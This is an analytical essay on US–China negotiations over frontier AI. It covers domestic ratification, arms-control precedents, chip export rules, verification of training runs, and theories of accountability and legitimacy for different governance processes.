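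The advantage has a drawback, because if B doubts that A can deliver, it will value A's promise less and ask for more in return. B may even exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer. So a president wants the other side to believe that the proposed deal is certain to pass at home and that a slightly more generous one would fail.

Putnam also expected self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and bargain harder over them, because most of their citizens lose little if talks fail. The United States and China are among the most self-sufficient countries in AI.

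### Three deals that ended early or lapsed

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have limited each country to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers at first, and later 2,250. Many senators already disliked the treaty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, which never took place. Even so, both governments said they would respect the limits, and the United States largely did so until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them. The two governments' informal commitments thus kept the limits in effect past the end of 1985, when the treaty would have expired.

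The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows the opposite problem. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. During the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to warn Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel it. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The other parties, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, wanted to continue but couldn't protect companies that traded with Iran from American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

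New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had stronger political backing at home. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, after Obama won over some doubters by promising to spend about $85 billion on the nuclear weapons complex over ten years. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of presidents and arms control, argues that dovish presidents can overcome domestic resistance by making deals like this with other politicians.

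The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. But both countries stayed within the numerical limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

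New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its limits voluntarily for another year, and Trump at first called this a good idea. Geo News' *Trump REJECTS Putin's proposal, calls for fresh nuclear framework* (2026) reported that he then rejected the offer and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The administration wanted China to take part, but China refused, saying its arsenal was far smaller.

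Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported no dialogue on a successor treaty. New START had lapsed partly because one of the two governments decided that an agreement between only the two of them was no longer enough.

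### Treaties and executive agreements

A US treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. A president can avoid this vote by making an executive agreement instead. Some of these agreements rest on a law or a majority vote in both chambers of Congress, while others rest on the president's authority alone. More than 90% of the international agreements the United States has made since the Second World War are executive agreements.

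An agreement that needs only the president's signature can take effect the same day, and the next president can end it just as fast. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared such agreements with treaties in 2019 and found that treaties tend to last longer. That may be partly because presidents send their most serious commitments to the Senate. Even a treaty gives limited protection against a determined president, since George W. Bush left the treaty on missile defences and Trump left the INF Treaty without a vote in Congress. But both treaties required six months' notice, which gives other countries time to respond and opponents at home time to object.

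US law limits the president's choice of form. It forbids any agreement that would limit American armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way unless the Senate approves it as a treaty or Congress authorises it by law. A pause in civilian AI training might fall outside this rule, but a ban on AI in certain weapons probably would be covered.

Congressional approval became harder for Trump to control after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The next day, the Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) listed 54 Senate seats for Democrats and their allies and 44 for Republicans, with two undecided. To ratify an AI treaty in the new Senate, Trump would need 21 to 23 votes from Democrats and their allies, even if every Republican supported it. Democrats could not ratify a treaty without at least 11 Republicans.

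From January, Democrats will also be able to block parts of Trump's legislative agenda, investigate his administration and hold up appointments (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). They can't easily cancel an executive agreement, because Trump could veto the attempt. But if he needed a new law to make companies obey a limit, he would need their votes. Some Democrats want stricter rules for AI companies and might welcome an AI deal, while others will be reluctant to give Trump a diplomatic success or to trust China.

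### Who would have to carry out an AI deal?

US law gives the government uneven power over AI developers. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to give security agencies their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release, but companies can decline. Yet the government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's models. It can evidently restrict who uses a finished model more easily than it can stop a company from training one.

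Both examples come from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks. It argues that Washington and Beijing share an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand frontier models are not the ones with power.

In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in testing frontier models. It depends on voluntary arrangements with developers and can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence but less experience judging how a model behaves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small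 and the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy.

China divides the work at least as finely. Separate bodies handle online content, industrial policy, economic planning, research and public security, and the armed forces have their own channel. The foreign ministry speaks for China in international AI talks but has no authority over these bodies. CAISI's closest Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

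Local officials in China don't always follow orders from the top either. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, some under-reported pollution to protect their factories, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a city with a prized AI laboratory might be just as protective of it.

Asia Society blames the gap for the collapse of the talks that opened in Geneva in 2024, which generalist diplomats and security officials ran. This is only one case, and the change of president might have ended the talks no matter who staffed them. Head Topics' November report *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* gives the argument some support, though. People quoted in it said that the incident channel was still not operating and that communication relied largely on direct contacts between senior officials.

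### The chip rule

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule on China's remote use of advanced AI chips. It took effect on the day of the meeting. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

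The Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If so, the department that leads the AI talks also wrote the restriction that overshadowed them. The rule can still look like a rival department undermining the negotiators, because the Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* says that Commerce was scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

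It may have been a bargaining move, since Trump has often threatened or imposed technology restrictions before meeting Xi. Or Commerce may have wanted others to share responsibility for a rule that was sure to anger Beijing. A foreign government could not easily tell which explanation was right, and would have to guess how far Bessent's promises bound the rest of the administration.

Beijing said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials had been complaining that too few minerals were arriving. Because the bargain was unwritten, each government could claim the other had broken it first.

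The rule depends heavily on people who attended neither set of talks. A data centre operator in Malaysia must find out who ultimately owns its customers, and the exporter must keep records of those checks. If the operator refuses to answer, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping anything. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. Any limit on China's computing power would therefore have to cover data centre operators and smugglers abroad as well as laboratories in China.

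The same document formally repealed a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. The next administration could treat the November rule the same way. Trump leaves office in January 2029, while China has no scheduled change of leader, so Beijing has more reason than Washington to worry about the other side's next leader.

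### What could inspectors check?

Verification can find some kinds of cheating on an AI deal much more easily than others. The table gives the position in 2026.

| What a deal might limit | What the other side could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Satellites can see construction, cooling equipment and power supply | What the site is computing, or work spread over many small sites |
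| Chips | Sales records, licences and customer checks | Smuggled chips and customers hidden behind other companies |
| Training runs | With access to the site, inspectors could examine records and software | Nearly everything, if they stay outside |
| Algorithmic work | Publications, patents and leaks | A small team's unpublished discovery |

Researchers have proposed ways to check training runs without giving away the model. In a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally record a kind of fingerprint of the model as it trains. The developer later shows inspectors how it trained the model, and they repeat a small part of the training to see whether the result matches the fingerprints. This could reveal that a developer misreported a declared run. But inspectors would first need to know where the relevant chips are, and nobody has yet used such a system to police an international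 agreement.

How reliable inspections need to be depends on how much a government could gain from one violation. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting any one forbidden training run. A government that carries out five runs has an 83% chance of being caught at least once, which might deter it if it needed many runs to gain much. But if a single run could produce the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent, the government would have a 70% chance of going undetected.

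Wagman is partly right that a US–China pact could work without trust. A government that can count its rival's large data centres doesn't have to take the rival's word for their number. New START's limits held for years after inspections stopped, and its chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, said that US intelligence could tell whether Russia was breaking its promises. But training runs are harder to count from a distance than missiles.

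Even perfect inspection would show a government only what its rival is doing now. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying, and the United States left the deal anyway. Verification helps against a government that cheats in secret, but it offers little protection against a legislature that votes no or a new president who openly ends the deal. To guard against those dangers, each side needs either some confidence in the other's politics or terms that leave it no worse off if the other quits. Such terms might have the governments take small steps in turn, so that neither gives up much before the other has done its part.

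### Does it help to include people early?

One view holds that people comply more readily with terms they helped to write. The chemical companies that advised on the Chemical Weapons Convention later lobbied the Senate to approve it. Putnam gives a similar example from American trade policy. In the 1960s, US negotiators agreed with other countries to abolish a method of valuing certain imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. A 1974 law then guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on the next trade agreement and set up committees through which industries could advise the negotiators. The industries could see what concessions their demands would require elsewhere. Robert Strauss, who led the later trade talks for the United States, said he spent as much time negotiating with Americans as with foreigners.

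The opposing view is that each new participant could veto a deal. Publicity can also bring in people who lose little if the talks fail, which shrinks the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home. Both sides in the Panama Canal talks seem to have lost room to compromise in this way, and most diplomats value secrecy for that reason. Woodrow Wilson instead took his case to the public in 1919, touring the United States to rally support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected the treaty.

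Including a group early can add a veto only if the group doesn't already have one. A company that can ignore an AI limit, or a Senate that can reject it, has a veto even if the negotiators exclude it. Excluding it only delays its refusal until after the leaders have publicly committed themselves. This is a strong reason to consult such actors before the text is final. The case for including a group that could not otherwise block the deal is weaker, because a formal vote would give it that power. The trade committees avoided this problem by giving industries a hearing without a vote.

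Consultation can still fail, even with people who have the power to block a deal. In 1977 the IMF's negotiator met Italian unions and left-wing parties and revised a loan programme to win their support. The Communist Party initially backed the revised terms, but its support collapsed when its factions quarrelled. Early talks also show a company that its consent is valuable. If the leading developer in the earlier example learned that the whole deal depended on its consent, it could demand far more than the cost of waiting another 4 months.

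The agreement Putnam admired most succeeded less because of formal consultation than because of allies inside each government. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to spend more to stimulate its economy, Japan to pursue faster growth, and Carter to let American oil prices rise. The governments carried out nearly all of this, even though Carter's decision came months after the Germans and Japanese had acted. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the foreigners were demanding, and the summit gave it the strength to prevail.

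A foreign demand to slow AI development would have some support among the American company heads who backed the idea in September, but less in the White House.

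## To whom would each kind of settlement answer?

Both sides of the dispute over frontier AI say their approach is accountable, but they mean different things by that. Supporters of a small negotiation point out that voters can remove a president, while supporters of a broad process point to the range of people consulted.

### What counts as accountability

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a single journalist.

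The consequences need not be legal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office usually cannot punish an agency for wasting money, but it can report the waste to a parliament that has the power to punish. One of Bovens's examples is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who gave a job to an acquaintance. The publicity ended her career, and the whole Commission resigned in 1999 after an inquiry into this and other failings. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had breached her duties, but it let her keep her pension.

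Bovens does not count publishing information or taking part in a decision as accountability, though people often call both by that name. Published information may never be examined by any particular forum. Participants give their views before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. A campaigner who comments on a draft treaty may improve it, but the comment does not make anyone answer for the result.

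Bovens's definition of accountability includes duties that actors impose on themselves, such as voluntary audits, so the White House accord can qualify even though the companies chose to sign it. It qualifies only if someone can question the auditor's findings and impose consequences on the company for a bad result.

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, also distinguish checks and balances, which work before a decision takes effect, from accountability, which works afterwards. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a means of accountability. On this view, the Senate's vote on a treaty is a check, so it can stop a bad AI deal but offers no remedy if an approved deal goes wrong.

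### Those who delegate power and those who live with its effects

Grant and Keohane describe two models of who is entitled to hold people with power accountable. In the delegation model, people with power answer to whoever entrusted them with it. In the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. A national election satisfies both, because the voters who choose a government also live under its laws.

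The two models lead to different conclusions in world politics. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, and its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz had to leave after he antagonised the US government. Under the delegation model, the Bank was working as it should, but under the participation model it ought to answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change. Bank officials and campaign groups therefore each think the other answers to nobody.

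The same disagreement arises over AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answers to President Trump, and Trump answers to American voters. A nurse in Nairobi whose hospital relies on an American model has entrusted power to neither of them, so she has no standing under the delegation model. Her claim could be as good as an American nurse's under the participation model.

Voters can delegate to a negotiator as an agent or as a trustee. They can judge an agent by whether she did what they wanted, but a trustee only by whether she stayed within the powers of her office and used her judgement for its proper purpose. Secret talks are easier to defend if the negotiator is a trustee, since a trustee may accept terms that voters dislike at first.

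### Seven ways to impose a cost

Grant and Keohane found seven mechanisms of accountability at work in world politics. Four rely mainly on delegation:

- Hierarchical: a superior can demote or dismiss a subordinate, as Trump could dismiss Bessent over a bad AI deal.
- Supervisory: one organisation oversees another, as governments oversee the World Bank through its executive board.
- Fiscal: a funder can demand reports and cut the budget, as governments do when they withhold their UN dues.
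- Legal: a court can make officials or organisations justify their conduct under formal rules.

The other three involve some form of participation:

- Market: investors and customers can take their money elsewhere.
- Peer: similar organisations judge one another and can stop cooperating. An AI laboratory that hid a security flaw might find that others no longer warned it about theirs.
- Public reputational: an organisation loses prestige and influence when people at large think worse of it.

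Grant and Keohane left elections out because no global institution faces them. The substitutes for elections do not give people equal power. An investor with a billion dollars in an AI company, for example, can impose a much larger cost on it than a customer who cancels a subscription. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* lists eight mechanisms that democratic societies use and notes that some are not themselves democratic.

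Grant and Keohane applied the list and concluded that bodies such as the World Bank, which critics often call unaccountable, face more constraints than companies, campaign groups or powerful states do. Governments supervise and fund these bodies and can remove their leaders. In 2003 the One World Trust, a British research group, rated 18 multilateral organisations, companies and campaign groups for accountability. It found no significant difference between the three types, and each had members near the top and the bottom. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that campaign groups are inherently accountable and companies are not.

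Great powers are the hardest to hold to account from outside. They don't depend on foreign aid, and few foreign courts can make them obey. Other governments can criticise them or refuse to cooperate, but that may achieve little if voters at home don't mind. Grant and Keohane saw one major exception in the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rulings bound even the strongest members. The United States has since weakened the WTO by blocking appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019.

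Two great powers can still restrain each other by refusing terms they dislike. Grant and Keohane call this a negotiation constraint rather than accountability, because neither side judges the other by a public standard. It protects third parties only if one negotiator happens to share their interests. Otherwise the negotiators may cooperate at everyone else's expense. This is a particular risk in the White House accord, because the six companies and the administration all want the American AI industry to grow.

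### The case for a closed door

Voters can more easily tell whom to blame for an agreement when two leaders sign it than when a thousand people have commented on the text and a committee has revised it several times. Grant and Keohane regard this as an advantage of delegation, because people who stayed out of a decision can judge it without defending their own part in it.

Privacy also makes concessions easier. Suppose an American negotiator asks China to accept ten inspections of its AI laboratories a year, China offers two, and both negotiators privately think six would be a good bargain. Voters who know little about inspections cannot tell whether a negotiator who comes down to six is wise or weak. If they are watching, she may stick to ten to look tough, and her Chinese counterpart may stick to two to look tough to his superiors. In private, either can suggest six and withdraw the offer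 if the other refuses.

Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used a game-theoretic model to compare open and closed negotiations. Public scrutiny makes it easier to hold officials to account, but it also encourages them to "posture by adopting overly aggressive bargaining positions", which makes a breakdown more likely. Another formal model, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, suggests that the least capable negotiators may cause the most trouble, because they bargain more aggressively when their superiors can watch in order to pass for skilled ones.

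The number of agreements signed is a poor measure of private diplomacy, because secrecy can also lead to terms that voters would reject. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60 of 100 public negotiations end in agreement, all on terms voters would accept, and that privacy raises the number to 90. If one in ten of the private deals contains something voters would have rejected, privacy produces 81 acceptable agreements and nine unacceptable ones. If one in three does, it produces 60 acceptable agreements, the same number as public negotiation, and 30 unacceptable ones.

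The argument for privacy also applies more to the talks than to their results. In 1918 Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", and one can agree that covenants should be open without agreeing that the talks should be. The negotiators in the inspection example may need privacy to get from ten and two to six, but keeping the number secret after they have agreed does not help them reach it. Some details have to stay confidential, such as how inspectors detect cheating, but the wish for frank talks does not explain why the American and Chinese governments have published no text on human control of military AI.

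### What can voters punish?

Voters can judge a leader only on what they know. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled a bargain in which a foreign government grants a leader a prestigious visit in exchange for a policy concession. When the leader's domestic rival can watch the whole negotiation, the exchange does not happen. When the negotiation is private, the rival sees the visit but only sometimes learns how large the concession was, so the exchange becomes possible. In the model, the exchange always benefits the foreign power. There is no evidence that Trump or Xi made such a trade in Beijing, Washington or Shenzhen, but voters who saw the ceremonies had few ways to rule it out.

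The timing of elections weakens the argument further. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen 16 days after the midterm elections, so American voters will not choose another Congress or president until November 2028. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can then punish only his party. Congress could impeach him, but removing him would take two-thirds of the senators present. Leading AI capabilities can spread within months. If a secret promise contributed to an accident in 2027, an election the next year would come too late to protect the victims.

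Xi faces no competitive election, but he depends on senior figures in the Communist Party. Grant and Keohane's delegation model allows for power that comes from an elite rather than the whole people. These senior figures may well punish a leader who concedes too much to Washington, but they have less reason to punish one whose bargain harms ordinary Chinese people who cannot organise against it.

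Company heads don't answer to voters either. They answer to directors and shareholders, whom Grant and Keohane consider unlikely to object when a company profits at outsiders' expense. Even their control can be weak. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors on any board committee that oversees its compliance with the accord.

Elections exclude most of the people an AI settlement could affect. About 155 million Americans voted for president in 2024, which is roughly 2% of the world's population. Better democracy at home would not solve this, because a president who obeyed American voters perfectly might still accept a serious risk to foreigners in return for a small benefit to Americans.

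Trade disputes provide some evidence that private bargains harm outsiders. When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the rules, the two begin with private consultations and often settle at that stage. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* compared trade flows after such disputes and found that the complaining country gained disproportionately from private settlements, even though WTO rules are meant to benefit all members. The disparity disappeared when a case went to a public ruling, and it was smaller when third countries had taken part in the consultations. But a settlement also tends to be less likely when third countries take part.

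A laboratory experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, points the same way. Participants who had to compete with one another used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When all messages were made public, they competed less and divided the gains more equally. The participants were bargaining over small sums of money and had no military secrets to protect, so the results may not carry over fully to negotiations on frontier AI.

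Public meetings do not guarantee open negotiations, however. *Negotiating with your mouth full* examines three decades of negotiations in the Council of the European Union, where national governments bargain over EU laws. It argues that as formal meetings become more public, negotiators have reason to move sensitive subjects to informal breaks, such as lunches. If cameras had to record every session of a US–China dialogue, negotiators might likewise take the important discussions elsewhere.

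### The case for hearing everyone

The participation model is based on the idea that people usually know and care more about their own interests than anyone else does. A safety engineer can say whether a test would detect a dangerous model, and a translator can say whether the model works badly in her language. Officials working alone would be unlikely to think of both points. If the process also requires drafters to publish their reasons, outsiders can find the weak ones.

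More reviewers catch more errors if they look in different places. If each of ten independent reviewers has a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 89%. If the ten instead form two groups, and everyone within a group notices the same things, the chance falls to 36%. A consultation with a thousand participants from similar companies may therefore be less useful than one with fifty people from very different backgrounds.

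Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give a further reason to value outsiders. Officials know far more about their own institution than any outsider does, but journalists, researchers and campaigners each hold some of the information. Because officials cannot predict who will put it together, they have a reason to behave well.

Outsiders can also draw conclusions when an institution withholds information. Buchanan and Keohane compare such an institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic look at it. The buyer can suspect a fault without finding one. An AI company that refused to publish even a one-line verdict from its auditor would raise the same suspicion.

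They acknowledge Stasavage's point that publicity can make negotiators posture, but still favour a strong presumption of transparency that particular circumstances can override. They argue that further public debate can correct the ill effects of too much openness, whereas the public cannot respond to a decision it does not know about. This is persuasive for most rules, but less so for information such as model weights or a method of making a pathogen, which debate cannot make secret again.

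### Who chose the participants?

Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, argued in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018) that there are no accepted rules for deciding who counts as a stakeholder, so whoever convenes the group usually decides. The convener can leave out likely critics, as the AI for Good commission left out civil society.

An open invitation avoids that problem, but it favours people whose employers pay for their time, as happened in the ICANN transfer. A volunteer who joined all 220 calls of the ICANN working group for two hours each and spent one minute on each of its 13,900 emails would have needed about 670 hours, or 17 working weeks.

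In 2016, the political scientist Jeanette Hofmann called the multi-stakeholder approach to internet governance a "fiction". She meant a shared idea that shapes how people act and keeps its appeal even when the practice falls short of promises such as global representation, not a lie told by its supporters. People who believe in it may keep trying to include more participants, but they may also assume that a well-attended meeting represents the whole world.

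For *Inequality and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2022), Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte interviewed more than 450 people involved in ICANN to test how far inequality damages confidence in such a process. Many saw large inequalities of influence and considered them a problem, but for the most part these people had no less confidence in ICANN than the others. This may be partly because people who lose confidence leave. In any case, we can infer little from the participants' confidence about what people who don't take part would think.

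Most participants also cannot be removed for representing others badly. Grant and Keohane found that campaign groups answer mainly to their donors and members, and seldom to the people they claim to speak for. If a group that spoke for Kenyan data workers accepted a clause that hurt them, the workers could complain but not choose a different representative.

Campaigners can also make mistakes that harm others. In 1995 Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil installation in the North Sea, and alleged that it contained 5,000 tons of oil. Shell gave up the plan after a costly media campaign. Greenpeace later admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. Greenpeace lost some credibility, which is a form of accountability, but the correction came after Shell had made its decision.

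Campaign groups generally have less power than governments or large companies, so their weak accountability does less damage. Grant and Keohane think it becomes a serious problem as a group gains influence. Campaigners would therefore need stricter rules about whom they represent if they voted on an AI settlement than if they only commented on it. The case for stricter rules is stronger for AI companies, which already have influence without a vote.

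### Legitimacy without a world electorate

Accountability is only part of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish the right to rule from the widespread belief that an institution has that right. Bernstein (2011) argues in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* that such beliefs depend on both the communities that must accept an institution's authority and wider norms. A company accord, for instance, needs acceptance from engineers and investors, while a UN body needs it from governments. But an arrangement could be accepted by its own community and still have no right to impose risks on people outside it.

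Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of that right. The first is the consent of states, which fails because a government that violates its people's rights has no legitimate authority to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. The second is the consent of democracies alone, which matters but leaves out everyone who does not live in one. The third is a global democracy where all people have an equal say, but the world lacks the institutions and shared public this would require.

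Under their own standard, rights-respecting democracies should continue to consent to the institution, and it must not persist in serious injustice, which they define mainly as violations of basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people could not readily get otherwise, and its conduct should roughly match its declared aims and procedures. It also has to provide enough information for outsiders to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge the terms on which it is held accountable.

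Broad membership alone does not meet these conditions. In the 1990s, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. An inquiry found that more than half of the companies involved had paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government and its associates, and that some administrators had profited too. Nearly every government belonged to the UN, but the programme's overseers did not follow the UN's own procedures.

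Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions that make rules and attach consequences to them, and neither the US–China channel nor the UN Dialogue does that yet. By their tests, the channel could pass on benefit if it prevented a crisis, but it would do badly on information. The Dialogue does much better on information but has not yet shown a benefit. A hotline that only carries warnings has less need of a right to rule than a body that can stop a training run, so the channel's secrecy would become harder to justify if the channel began to set limits.

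Many supporters of a broad process rely on a simpler rule, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Grant and Keohane object that it would entitle every buyer of petrol to take part in OPEC meetings, where oil-exporting countries meet. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who belongs to the group. To be safe, the group would have to include anyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody.

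The principle becomes more workable if people's influence varies with what they have at stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010. Brazil has little at stake in how the United States and China staff a hotline, but much more in whether they permit a system that could cause a worldwide disaster, or in a chip rule that restricts its own data centres. A country's claim to a say would then depend on the term, as the number of necessary parties does. But a country with a strong claim isn't always a necessary party, because it can have a great deal to lose from an agreement it is unable to defeat.

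In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that undemocratic international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve. He also argues that justice between people in different countries does not yet require a common legal order that greatly reduces national sovereignty, because they do not depend on one another closely enough. AI could weaken that premise. If a single laboratory's mistake could endanger people everywhere, they would depend on one another about as closely as people can.

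In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that debates about AI governance focus on avoiding bad outcomes and neglect how decisions are made. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of existing global AI governance lacks properties it needs to be legitimate. In a shorter paper that year, they ask whether technology companies could make up for the democratic deficit. They find that companies can improve transparency and accountability but lack the right kind of authority to make governance democratic.

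Taken strictly, Erman and Furendal's argument would count against almost every settlement now on offer, including a pact that prevented a catastrophe. But a good result can be weighed against a fair procedure, and in an emergency most people would probably accept a pact made by two governments. The argument is stronger after the emergency, when the two governments might want to keep the powers they had taken.

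### A voice or a sanction?

The table separates the right to be heard from the power to impose a cost.

| Process | Who can demand an account | What is public | Who can impose consequences | Who has at most a voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Each government from the other; Congress from US officials; party leaders from Chinese officials | Separate summaries of the talks, but no procedure for alerts | Either government, by withdrawing; Congress and US voters; party leaders in China | Other countries, companies' customers |
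| White House accord | Company boards; a White House overseer, in a role not yet clear; Congress, through hearings | The accord, but not necessarily the audits | Boards, investors, customers and staff; no penalties in the accord | Foreign governments, most people who live with the effects |
| EU code | The EU's AI Office from companies; the European Parliament and courts from the Commission | The code and its signatories; summaries of some company reports | The Commission, through fines under the AI Act; courts can review them | Most of the nearly 1,000 participants, people outside the EU |
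| UN Dialogue | The General Assembly from the co-chairs; nobody from companies | Submissions, a summary and the scientific panel's report | The Assembly can end the Dialogue; nobody can penalise a developer | Everyone who takes part, as far as developers are concerned |

The EU code comes closest to Bovens's definition, because a regulator can question companies and fine them. The regulator has to answer too, since a court can cancel a fine and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The thousand participants had a say in the text, but very few of them could do anything to a company that ignored it.

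Anyone could send a submission to the Dialogue in Geneva, but no developer has to reply to one. The two governments in the US–China channel have great power over AI developers, but they owe hardly anyone outside their own countries an explanation.

People who can't impose a sanction can still help bring one about by informing somebody who can. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that civil-society groups are better at monitoring institutions and legislatures are better at punishing them. A researcher who finds that an AI company misreported a test can't fine it, but she can tell the AI Office or a congressional committee. This works only where the researcher can get the information and the official wants to act on it. *The scope of accountability of international organisations* argues that the exercise of power, institutional design and public attention all influence what kinds of accountability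 an organisation can deliver. For example, a widely reported fault is more likely to lead to a hearing than an equally serious one disclosed only in a technical appendix.

If an agent built on an American model disabled several hospitals in Brazil, Washington might alert Beijing through the channel, but it has made no such arrangement with Brasília. The company's auditor might criticise its controls in a report that no Brazilian would see. The European Commission might fine the company for breaking European law, and keep the money. At the next UN Dialogue, Brazil's minister could tell 160 other delegations what had happened.

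Brazil's most effective sanction would be its own law. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's social network X, which had refused to remove certain accounts and to appoint a legal representative in the country. X did not want to lose its millions of users in Brazil, so it complied and paid its fines, and the court restored access in October. A country with half a million people could pass the same law, but an AI company might stop serving it.

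## Can a small negotiation be joined to broad consent?

Most lasting settlements have combined a small negotiation with broad consent. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and nearly every other state later joined it. The EU's thirteen drafters worked under a law that an elected parliament had already passed. Negotiators on frontier AI could plan such a combination from the start, and how much say everyone else had would depend largely on whether broad consent came before or after the drafting.

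### Four designs

A core group can agree on a text and invite others to join, as happened with the NPT and the 1963 test ban. The core can move quickly because it has few people to satisfy. A country invited later can accept or refuse the terms, and it has bargaining power only if the core needs its signature.

The broad body can also go first, setting the aims and limits of a mandate before a few people negotiate the details. It is hard to decide how tightly to write the mandate. If 160 governments told their negotiators to make AI "safe and fair", the negotiators could agree to almost anything, but if the governments demanded exactly six inspections a year, the negotiators would have nothing to trade.

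A few people could also draft the text and submit it to legislatures or an international assembly. The members see the terms before they take effect, but they usually have to accept or reject them as a whole.

The remaining design divides the work by subject; leaders settle security limits, while open bodies write technical standards and distribute benefits. Nuclear diplomacy worked partly this way. Washington and Moscow negotiated over their own missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with its broad membership, wrote safety standards and helped poorer countries use nuclear medicine.

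Dividing the subjects between two groups can cause trouble. Suppose leaders limit training runs to 10²⁷ calculations and let a standards body decide how to count them. If it counts only the first phase of training, a developer can run another 10²⁷ calculations in later phases, for twice the total the leaders meant to allow.

| Design | Who can block | Who can amend | When the public learns the terms |
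|---|---|---|---|
| Core group, then accession | Each core member; a later country only if the deal needs it | The core, unless it shares the power | Usually when the core signs |
| Broad mandate, few negotiators | The broad body at the start, and at the end if it must approve the result | The negotiators, within the mandate | The aims at the start, the details when drafts appear |
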